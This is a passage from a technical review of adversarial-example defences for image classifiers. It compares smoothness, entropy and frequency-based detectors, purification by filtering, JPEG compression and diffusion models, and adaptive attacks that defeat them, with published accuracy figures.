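| Repeated steps from a random start, same budget | 93.3% | 6.2% |
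| DeepFool | 53.2% | 35–40% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 51.0% | 42% |

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest change that misleads the network, whereas the other three attacks have a fixed limit on the size of the change. All five nearly always succeeded, so the attacker loses little by choosing a change too small for this detector to find. To catch the two fainter attacks, Harder and colleagues had to analyse the network's internal responses instead of the image, so that version does not rely on photographs being smooth. It classified about 86% of images correctly as clean or attacked.

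Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies matter for detection. They divided the spectrum, numbered from 0 to 32, into four bands. Either middle band alone worked almost as well as the full spectrum, while the first and last bands were close to guessing. They concluded that attacks mainly affect middle frequencies.

The order in which the frequencies were listed may be a simpler explanation. A row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles, and the usual output of a Fourier transform lists most frequencies twice, with the highest in the middle. This order would explain why the two outer bands gave similar results, as did the two middle ones. If the experiment used this order, the informative frequencies were the high ones. That would also fit the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured for perturbations against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Photographs have little power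 at high frequencies, so the same amount of added power stands out more there.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent detectors calculate entropy from something other than pixel values. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a score called Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy, which is based on the model's confidence as a mask moves across the image. Such a score measures how fragile the model's answer is, so it could detect even a perfectly smooth attack. The same paper describes a detector by Ryu and Choi (2024) that uses pixel values, comparing the entropy of an image before and after reducing its number of colour levels.

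*SpaNN* looks for several patches at once using saliency, which is how strongly each part of the image affects the network. It applies a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. Two patch defences from 2026, *STRAP-ViT* for transformers and *PatchBlock* for small embedded devices, still cite *Jedi*, which uses entropy in the older sense.

A detector that uses only pixels could also screen images for a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images. But people give these models many screenshots, documents and diagrams, so thresholds set on photographs would not suit these inputs.

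### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of attacked images, wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one image in 10,000 is attacked. Of a million images, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

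The same calculation, with the same rate of attack, gives the following for the CIFAR-10 results above.

| Detector | Detected | False positives | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene statistics, original test | 100% | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| Scene statistics, wider test | 47.9% | 6.6% | 0.07% |
| Frequencies, repeated steps | 93.5% | 6.5% | 0.14% |

In the original frequency test, 93.5% of the alarms for repeated steps were real, because half of the images were attacked. Attack rates in practice depend on the setting. If one image in 100 is attacked, and the detector catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, about half of its alarms are real.

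The same detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct when one image in 10,000 is attacked. Even with no false alarms, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 clean images to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

A defender could send every flagged image to a second detector. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 90 attacks and 100 clean images out of the million would still be flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But detectors that rely on similar statistics tend to fail on the same images. A photograph of foliage that exceeds a limit on total variation will probably exceed a limit on edge density as well, so the second detector would remove fewer false alarms than an independent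 one.

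## Experiments in removing perturbations by smoothing

Purification processes every image before the classifier receives it, so the defender does not have to detect attacks, set a detection threshold or deal with false alarms. But clean photographs also lose some detail, and the classifier may make more mistakes on them. Researchers therefore report accuracy on both attacked and clean images.

Removing perturbations by smoothing is based on image restoration. The defender treats the perturbation as noise and looks for an image that is close to the one received but more probable under a smoothness prior. If the perturbation is the least probable part of the image, this should remove it and keep the content. Most early experiments used fixed attacks, so they can show that a filter destroys certain existing perturbations, but not that an attacker couldn't find one that survives.

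### Rebuilding an image from half of its values

The defence in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* first tosses a coin for every value in the image and keeps about half of them. It then finds the image $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert M \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + 0.03\,TV(z),$$

where $x$ is the image received, $M$ is 1 for kept values and 0 for dropped ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids value by value. The first term measures disagreement with the kept values, and the second favours smooth images. This version of TV takes the square root of the summed squared differences between each row and the next, does the same for columns, and adds up the results. The whole expression is convex, so a standard solver can find the best $z$.

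The program fills each gap from its surroundings, so a dropped value has no influence on the result. About 94% of dropped values have at least one kept value among their four neighbours. Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of plus and minus 8 steps to a clear sky. The kept values are then a random mixture of raised and lowered ones, and the smoothest image that roughly fits them is close to the original sky. If the attacker instead adds 8 steps everywhere, all the kept values are lighter by the same amount, and the reconstruction keeps the whole shift.

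Image quilting, from the same paper, uses pieces of real photographs instead of a penalty. The program has a million squares of 5 by 5 pixels from ImageNet's training photographs. At each point of a grid, it finds the squares most similar to that part of the input, picks one, and trims the overlaps so that the joins are hard to see. Every pixel of the result comes from a clean photograph, but the attack may still work, because the program chooses squares that resemble the attacked image. If the attacker has made a sky greener, the most similar squares will probably show a greener sky.

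The experiments used ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. The size of each perturbation (the square root of its summed squares) was about 6% of the image's, or roughly 8 steps out of 255 per value for an image of medium brightness. The attacker did not know about the defence. With either method, a network trained on ordinary photographs classified 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images without a defence. Quilting also greatly reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

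Accuracy improved when the researchers retrained the network on processed images. The table shows the results for attacks on the original network and for new attacks on the retrained networks.

| Attack | Quilting, attack on original network | Quilting, attack on retrained network | TV, attack on retrained network | Random crops, attack on retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
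| One step | 65.5% | 39.6% | 31.4% | 49.5% |
| Repeated steps | 65.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 44.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% | 48.4% | 41.1% |

Quilting appeared to be an excellent defence when the attacker used the original network to craft the attack. When the attacker used the retrained network instead, accuracy fell by at least 25 percentage points, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the quilting. High accuracy against a fixed attack can therefore depend heavily on which network the attacker used.

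The random-crop defence cuts 30 small squares from the image at random, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions. It did about as well as TV overall, although it uses no smoothness prior. Many kinds of disturbance evidently weaken a fixed attack, so these results are only weak evidence that TV works because photographs are smooth.

### Median filters and reduced colour depth

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested filters that need no optimisation. One reduces the number of colour levels. To keep $b$ bits, it multiplies each value between 0 and 1 by $2^b - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^b - 1$. Four bits leave 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If an attacker raises a value by 4 steps, rounding removes the change about three times in four and otherwise enlarges it to 17 steps. A faint change across the whole image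 therefore becomes a stronger change at scattered pixels. The filter treats each pixel separately, so it doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels being similar.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks but keeps most edges sharp. A non-local means filter averages small areas that look alike, even if they are some distance apart.

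The table gives the ImageNet results for MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The Carlini and Wagner attacks included one that searches for a faint change and one that changes as few pixels as possible. Each range covers the results for two choices of wrong answer.

| Filter | One step, budget 2/255 | Repeated steps, budget 1/255 | Faint change | Few pixels | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
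| None | 1% | 0% | 3–10% | 0% | 69.7% |
| 4-bit colour | 5% | 4% | 82–84% | 38–67% | 68.0% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 22% | 28% | 81–84% | 85% | 65.4% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 33% | 41% | 77–79% | 79–81% | 62.1% |
| Non-local means | 10% | 25% | 86–87% | 43–47% | 65.4% |

The attacks used 100 photographs that the network had originally classified correctly, whereas the clean images included some that it misclassified. The 85% accuracy under attack therefore does not mean that the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

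All the filters worked well against faint changes but poorly against the one-step attack, whose total change was about three to four and a half times as large. The median filters were best against attacks on a few pixels, which resemble the specks these filters were designed to remove. A 2-by-2 median filter lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.3 percentage points for ImageNet and 5.5 for CIFAR-10, but by only 0.15 for handwritten digits, which contain little texture.

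Xu and colleagues proposed using filters to detect attacks by comparing the network's outputs before and after filtering. This comparison measures how stable the output is rather than how rough the image is. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of clean images, a combination of three filters detected 86% of successful attacks on ImageNet, but only 43% of successful one-step attacks. Xu and colleagues did not recommend any single filter as a defence. They gave the example of a filter that reduces images to black and white. An attacker can arrange pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 so that the image looks plain grey but becomes any chosen black-and-white picture after filtering.

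### JPEG compression

JPEG compression rounds fine patterns more heavily than coarse ones, so it should also weaken a rough perturbation. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) adds that compressing a perturbed image again might move it back towards the images on which the network was trained. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, and a perturbation will almost certainly produce an image that JPEG compression could not have produced.

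In one experiment, images were perturbed in a single step to attack a network called OverFeat, then saved at JPEG quality 75 out of 100. On clean photographs, the label that the network ranked first had an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

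The researchers also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that compression had made to each attacked image, moved them to random positions and added them to the attacked image. This lowered the network's confidence in the original answer even further than the attack alone had. The benefit of JPEG compression therefore depends on where it changes the image.

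*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the improvement from compression mainly to the loss of high frequencies, and reports that the newer JPEG2000 format worked better, especially at strong compression. *Shield* (2018) compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a JPEG quality chosen randomly from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Against DeepFool, a fixed attack, this removed up to 94% of the manipulation, slightly less than the 98% for ordinary JPEG. The randomness was meant to make the processing harder for an attacker to predict, which can't be tested with a fixed attack.

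These filters soon became standard tools. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a free software library that includes colour-depth reduction, spatial smoothing, JPEG compression and TV minimisation.

### Local gradient smoothing for adversarial patches

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a filter designed for faint noise may hardly affect it. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed a defence that acts only on the roughest parts of an image:

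1. Measure how steeply the pixel values change at each point, and rescale the results so that the steepest point in the image has a score of 1 and the flattest has 0.
2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and select those with an average score above 0.1.
3. Within the selected blocks, multiply each pixel value by $1 - \lambda g$, or by zero if this is negative. Here $g$ is the pixel's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence.

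Despite its name, this method pushes pixel values towards zero instead of averaging them with their neighbours. At a strength of 2.3, every selected pixel with a score above about 0.43 becomes exactly zero. A patch smooth enough to keep every block's average score below 0.1 would pass through unchanged.

The table compares this defence with other filters on the Inception-v3 network, at settings that give similar accuracy on clean photographs. The small patches came from an attack called LaVAN and covered 2% of the image. The large patches covered 10%, and the attacker had designed them to work in many positions.

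| Defence | Clean photographs | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 49.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 45% |
| TV minimisation | 70.2% | 14.5% | 1% |
| 3-bit colour | 72.8% | 13.4% | 0% |

The large-patch results cover 1,000 images that the undefended network misclassified as a toaster with high confidence, so they can be compared with one another but not with the results in the other columns.

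Total variation minimisation failed almost completely against both patches. Naseer and colleagues explain that it removes small variations, whereas a patch consists of large ones in a concentrated area. The median filter did well against the small patch, but that attack is unusually fragile. It stops working if the patch moves even slightly, so a filter that alters the patch's fine detail could easily disable it. The filter's weaker result against the large patch is probably more representative of how it would perform against patches designed for the physical world, though the difference in size also matters.

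### More smoothing and less texture

Naseer and colleagues also tested four of the defences, including JPEG compression, at several strengths on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Their JPEG results show how the benefits and drawbacks change as compression becomes stronger.

| JPEG quality | Clean photographs | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
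| 80 | 74.4% | 18.1% | 2.1% |
| 60 | 72.7% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 71.2% | 37.1% | 12.7% |
| 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 60.3% | 53.1% | 43.6% |

Lowering the compression quality from 80 to 40 reduced accuracy on clean photographs by about 3 percentage points and raised it by 19 on those with a small patch. Lowering it from 20 to 10 reduced accuracy on clean photographs by 7 points and raised it by only 0.3 on those with the small patch. At that quality, compression had removed so much detail that the network often failed even without a patch. Fur, leaves and fabric contain the same high frequencies as a rough perturbation, and a network trained on ordinary photographs relies partly on such textures. The best compression strength also depends on the attack, since the larger patch still needed the strongest compression.

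Whether smoothing is worth the lost accuracy on clean photographs depends on how common attacks are. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowers accuracy by 8 points on clean photographs and raises it by 42 points on those with a small patch, so it increases overall accuracy only if more than 16% of images contain such a patch. For local gradient smoothing at a strength of 2.3, the threshold is about 7%. A defender may still accept the loss when attacks are rarer if mistakes chosen by an attacker do far more harm than ordinary ones.

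### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can replace removed detail with plausible new detail, which should reduce the cost to clean images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the image received, $x$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

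where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender chooses a higher noise level. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small, partly random steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither model has to train on attacked images.

The added noise is much stronger than the adversarial perturbation. Under the usual noise schedule for diffusion models, the settings used by Nie and colleagues correspond to a standard deviation of about 43 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 66 on ImageNet, while the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8 and 4 steps respectively. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones.

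Adding noise does not hide every difference between the attacked and clean images, however. Noise of 43 steps hides a change of 8 steps in any single value, but a smooth change affects many values in the same way. Averaging one colour channel over an area of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the noise to about 2.7 steps, so a uniform shift of 8 steps would stand out. The model could then restore the area in its shifted colour, because a slightly lighter wall is as plausible as a darker one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't defend against colour corruptions.

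The experiments used both a fixed attack and attacks aimed at the whole defence, including the denoising. The classifiers were WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| Fixed attack | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Attack on the whole defence | 70.6% | 40.9% |
| Time per image without DiffPure | 0.055 seconds | 0.062 seconds |
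| Time per image with DiffPure | about 10.6 seconds | about 17.1 seconds |

The fixed attack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero but had almost no effect on those defended by DiffPure. That test alone would have overstated DiffPure's robustness, because an attack on the whole defence lowered ImageNet accuracy by 27 percentage points from the clean result. DiffPure still did better than the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, the best of which reached 37.9% with ResNet-50, but later researchers questioned whether the attack on the whole defence was strong enough.

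The learned prior seems to be only part of the reason for the CIFAR-10 result. When Nie and colleagues kept the same diffusion model but replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%. Much of the measured protection therefore came from randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how to change the image.

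The method is too slow for most real-time uses. It needs about 100 denoising steps for a CIFAR-10 image and 150 for an ImageNet image, and each step runs a large network. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) identifies this computing time as a critical limit on practical use.

The trade-off between smoothing and clean accuracy remains with diffusion models. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet results for DiffPure at three noise levels under iterative attacks. From the lowest level to the middle one, accuracy on clean images fell from 74.0% to 72.9%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from 40.6% to 48.2%. At the highest level, both fell, to 61.7% and 41.7%, because too much noise erases the object along with the perturbation.

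One response is to choose the noise level separately for each input. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method that bases this choice on how strongly the diffusion model would change the input. Such a method might add more noise to an ordinary photograph with dense texture than to a plain one.

Purification can also help someone defeat a perturbation that protects a photograph. *I2V-DETACH* (2026) adds such perturbations to stop people from turning a photograph into a video without permission. It tests them against JPEG compression, random noise, repeated edge-preserving smoothing, and GridPure, which applies DiffPure in small steps to each part of a large image.

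### Treating low and high frequencies differently

DiffPure adds noise at every frequency, including those that the attack has barely changed. Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images and found that the damage tended to increase with frequency. Their method, FreqPure, therefore keeps more of the coarse pattern. It describes each wave in the image by its amplitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which is its position. At every denoising step it does the following:

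1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and split this estimate into waves.
2. Replace the amplitudes of the low-frequency waves with those of the image received.
3. Allow the phases of the low-frequency waves to differ from those of the image received by only a limited amount, because attacks disturb phase at all frequencies.
4. Leave the high frequencies as the model estimated them, recombine the waves and continue denoising.

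On ImageNet, FreqPure correctly classified 71.9% of clean images and 59.8% of attacked ones. DiffPure correctly classified at most 48.2% of images under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, FreqPure correctly classified 92.2% of clean images and 59.4% of images attacked in repeated steps, compared with 90.1% and 56.8% for DiffPure.

FreqPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy was much higher, at 77.4%, under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that is usually a harder test than plain repeated steps. This suggests that AutoAttack often failed to find perturbations that would have worked, so the lower figure is the better guide. Pei and colleagues themselves say that it remains difficult to calculate the attacker's best direction through such a defence both accurately and quickly. *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps FreqPure's treatment of low frequencies and varies the noise in the first stage to suppress the adversarial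 signal more selectively.

FreqPure depends on the attacker leaving the low frequencies mostly intact. Guo, Frank and Weinberger had already built successful perturbations from only the lowest frequencies in 2018. FreqPure would copy the amplitudes of such a perturbation back into the image at every denoising step and keep its phases close to the attacker's.

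## Tests by attackers who know the defence

A fixed attack only has to mislead the classifier, whereas an adaptive attack has to mislead it after the defence has processed the image. If $g$ is the defence and $f$ the classifier, the accuracy that a defender needs to know, over $N$ test images, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\min_{r\in B}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(g(x_n+r))=y_n\big].$$

Here $x_n$ is an image with the correct label $y_n$, and $B$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The bold 1 equals 1 when the defended classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if no perturbation in $B$ causes a mistake. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run an attack and report the accuracy under that attack. This figure is never lower than the true accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak.

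Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require an adaptive attacker to wait until the defence is completely specified. The attacker may then use any knowledge of the defence except the outcome of its random choices. Because one successful method refutes a defence, the defender has to show that no method can succeed.

### Missing and random gradients

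White-box attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how the model's answer changes with each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model any safer. For example, if a defence rounds colours to 16 levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and the attacker learns nothing from it, although a slightly larger change would alter the rounded value.

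Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. It also arises when a defence makes random choices, because a direction that works for one choice may fail for the next. Another cause is a defence that repeats a calculation so often that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. TV minimisation and image quilting are both random and lack usable gradients, and *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* had attributed their strength to these two properties.

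An attacker can use an approximate slope where the true one is missing, and average over the defence's random choices. A good approximation is easy to find for simple filters, because a filter that preserves clean photographs must return an image close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter them considerably. This is one reason diffusion purifiers took longer to test properly.

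Plain blurring doesn't hide the gradient from an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square. The filter undid 80% of attacks that weren't adapted to it. But averaging is a convolution, like those in the network's own layers, so an attacker can treat the filter as one more layer. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the attack needed no larger a change to the image than it did without the filter.

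### Total variation, quilting and learned priors

Athalye and colleagues attacked TV minimisation and quilting on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the Inception-v3 network. They limited changes to the smallest size tested in the original experiments, about 1% of the image's magnitude, or roughly 1.3 steps out of 255 per value. The best of the original defences had kept accuracy above 60% against changes of that size. The adaptive attack reduced it to 0% and made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, but that protection depends on keeping the details secret.

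PixelDefend, a purifier for CIFAR-10, has a better model of photographs but was still vulnerable to attackers who knew the defence. It uses a neural network trained on images to search near the received image for a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and described an attack on the whole system as impractical, partly because of the computation involved. Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system and reduced accuracy to 9%.

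They also examined Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. They found that some of the generator's own images mislead the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would return such an image unchanged, since it is already as natural as the defence can require. Any image prior has this problem, because it measures how probable an image is, not whether a particular classifier will label it correctly. Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, and the practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

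### Detectors

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested by searching for image changes that made the classifier err and also escaped detection. The detector closest to a smoothness check used principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much of the variation in a collection of images they account for. In photographs, these patterns run from coarse to fine. On handwritten digits, attacked images contained much more of the last components than clean images did.

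The detector could identify attacked digits because of the blank border around each one. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean images, and the attacks changed them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. On the digits, an attacker could evade the detector by not changing the last components.

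Some defences did force the attacker to make larger changes:

| Defence | Images | Size of change needed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 blur | Digits | 1.0 times |
| Separate network trained to spot attacks | Digits | 1.1 times |
| Network that inspects the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 times |
| Comparison with the inner responses to clean images | Digits | 1.9 times |
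| Randomly switching off parts of the classifier | Digits | 1.8 times |
| Randomly switching off parts of the classifier | CIFAR-10 | about 5 times |

The changes remained invisible even when they were five times larger. An initial adaptive attack on the defence failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. A version with a different objective succeeded 98% of the time. A defence may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was badly designed.

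None of the ten detectors measured the TV or entropy of blocks, so these results are only indirect evidence about detectors that do. Carlini and Wagner found that the detectors working directly on pixel values were among the easier to defeat, and attributed this to the detectors' simplicity.

### Local gradient smoothing

Naseer and colleagues' defence against patches dims the areas where pixel values change most steeply. They reported that it withstood attacks using approximate gradients. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested it again with an attacker who included the dimming step when calculating the attack. They also tested digital watermarking, which masks areas where the classifier is unusually sensitive, whether or not those areas are smooth. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

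| Patch size in pixels | Local gradient smoothing, fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Digital watermarking, fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 by 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so these figures may still overstate how well the defences work. Selecting blocks by a threshold gives the attacker no usable slope, but the dimming does, which was enough for the attack to work. Digital watermarking failed similarly, which suggests that the problem is broader than a poor measure of smoothness.

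### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues attacked their whole defence, DiffPure, when they introduced it. Calculating the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps took too much memory to be practical, so they used a substitute that depended on a numerical solver, which can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated gradients through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

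| Defence | Earlier type of attack | Direct or shortened gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP (guided diffusion) | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP (a related noise-based method) | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (no diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0% |

The choice of attack mattered as much as the gradient. With the improved gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under a plain repeated-step attack that averaged over the randomness. *ADBM* (2024) calculated the gradient through the full process and got 45.8%, close to Lee and Kim's result. By this measure DiffPure still gave a real benefit, since the undefended network gets almost everything wrong under attack.

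That benefit shrinks if the attacker can try more than once. DiffPure adds fresh random noise each time, so the same attacked image may fail on one submission and succeed on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates this risk. If the defended classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, a single test will usually count the image as safe, but the chance of ten correct answers in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The risk is higher for a spam filter, where the attacker can often keep trying, than for a login system that might block someone after ten failures.

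Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in earlier gradient calculations and allowed repeated tries, and accuracy fell below 17.2%. They argue that the attack acts mainly on the diffusion model, a neural network that can itself be steered into generating an image of the wrong class. The theory behind purification assumes that the model's output follows the distribution of natural photographs, and a perturbation can make that assumption false.

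A defender can respond by purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 90% chance of a correct answer, a vote among nine is right 99.9% of the time. But if the attack lowers that chance to 40%, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. Kassis and colleagues found that voting partly helped against ordinary size-limited attacks.

Smooth perturbations then defeated the vote as well. Kassis and colleagues built perturbations from low frequencies, taking account of the links between neighbouring pixels, and accuracy fell to about 0%. They explain that the random noise hides changes to single pixels better than it hides small changes spread over many. This attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so its result isn't directly comparable with the table. It is still the clearest evidence against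 relying on roughness, because the perturbation that succeeded was closer to the statistics of photographs.

### Signs of an unreliable test

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence has merely obscured its gradients. For example, a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, or an attack may fail even with an unlimited budget. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't cover every case. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also notes that it is nontrivial to tell whether a defence is robust or just difficult to attack.

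Attacks on robust models have produced perturbations that look meaningful to people, but such perturbations are poor evidence that a defence works. Attackers found them when testing "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that classifies an image from several resolutions at once and that also did well against AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that obscured gradients had distorted the original tests and that the defence was less robust than its designers had claimed. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable perturbations and proved weak on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack.

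### Total variation inside the network

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2020) reports the most favourable result for a smoothness penalty. The paper defends a small traffic-sign classifier against an attack that adds black and white stickers to stop signs. The stickers made little visible difference to the photograph's frequency spectrum but caused sharp spikes in the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its first layer produces.

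Raju and Lipasti first applied filters to images designed to mislead the unfiltered network. A 5-by-5 blur filter reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 67.5% when they applied it to the photograph, and to 17.5% when they applied it to the feature maps. They then trained networks to keep the feature maps smooth by adding the maps' total variation (TV) to the training penalty. The table gives the attacker's success rate for the easiest of 17 wrong answers.

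| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | White-box attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91% | 90% | |
| TV penalty on feature maps | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Penalty on high frequencies | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Trained 5-by-5 blur of feature maps | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 20% | |

The TV penalty did about as well as adversarial training and reduced accuracy on clean signs less. It was the only one of the three smoothing methods in the table whose results changed little under the adapted attack.

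The 20% success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 8 successes on 40 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. The adapted attack also had to keep the feature maps smooth, which restricted it for no clear benefit because the trained network doesn't reject rough ones. It changed the images only about a fifth as much as the ordinary white-box attack did, which suggests that it was held back and that a better attack might succeed more often.

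The protection was also specific to stickers. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against every version of BlurNet. None of the re-evaluations described above includes BlurNet, and the 20% figure comes from its designers' own test.

### A diffusion defence from 2026

Papers on some newer purifiers report much better results than DiffPure's under adaptive attack. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. Estimates made with heavy noise give a smoothed overall structure that is less sensitive to the perturbation, and those made with light noise restore detail. It repeatedly adjusts the image towards the combined estimate. Another version adds a model of typical perturbations, trained on example attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for the versions that use two noise levels.

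| Attack | TARO | TARO with a perturbation model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| Repeated steps, simplified gradients, 8/255 | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| AutoAttack through the full process, 128 images | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| Low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, 64 images | | 90.1% |

In the same comparison, adversarially trained networks scored 65% to 66% under the repeated-step attack, and a version of DiffPure scored 0% under the low-frequency attack. If the results hold, purification can resist even smooth perturbations designed to defeat it.

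The version without a perturbation model is the better test of an image prior, and its accuracy fell by 17 points when the attack went through the full process. The 71.1% figure comes from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points. Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack a relatively weak test of random purifiers. The version with a perturbation model did better, but it depends partly on knowing what attacks look like. Wesego and Rooshenas took more care than most designers to keep the attacker's gradients intact, and removing a step that might have obscured them lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But they tested their own defence, and several earlier purifiers lost most of their reported accuracy when other researchers attacked them.

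### How many patterns remain

Smoothness requirements in general may be unable to rule out attacks, because they can leave an attacker many values to choose. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker sets values only on a 28-by-28 grid in each channel and interpolates smoothly between them, the perturbation is smooth but the attacker still has 2,352 values to choose.

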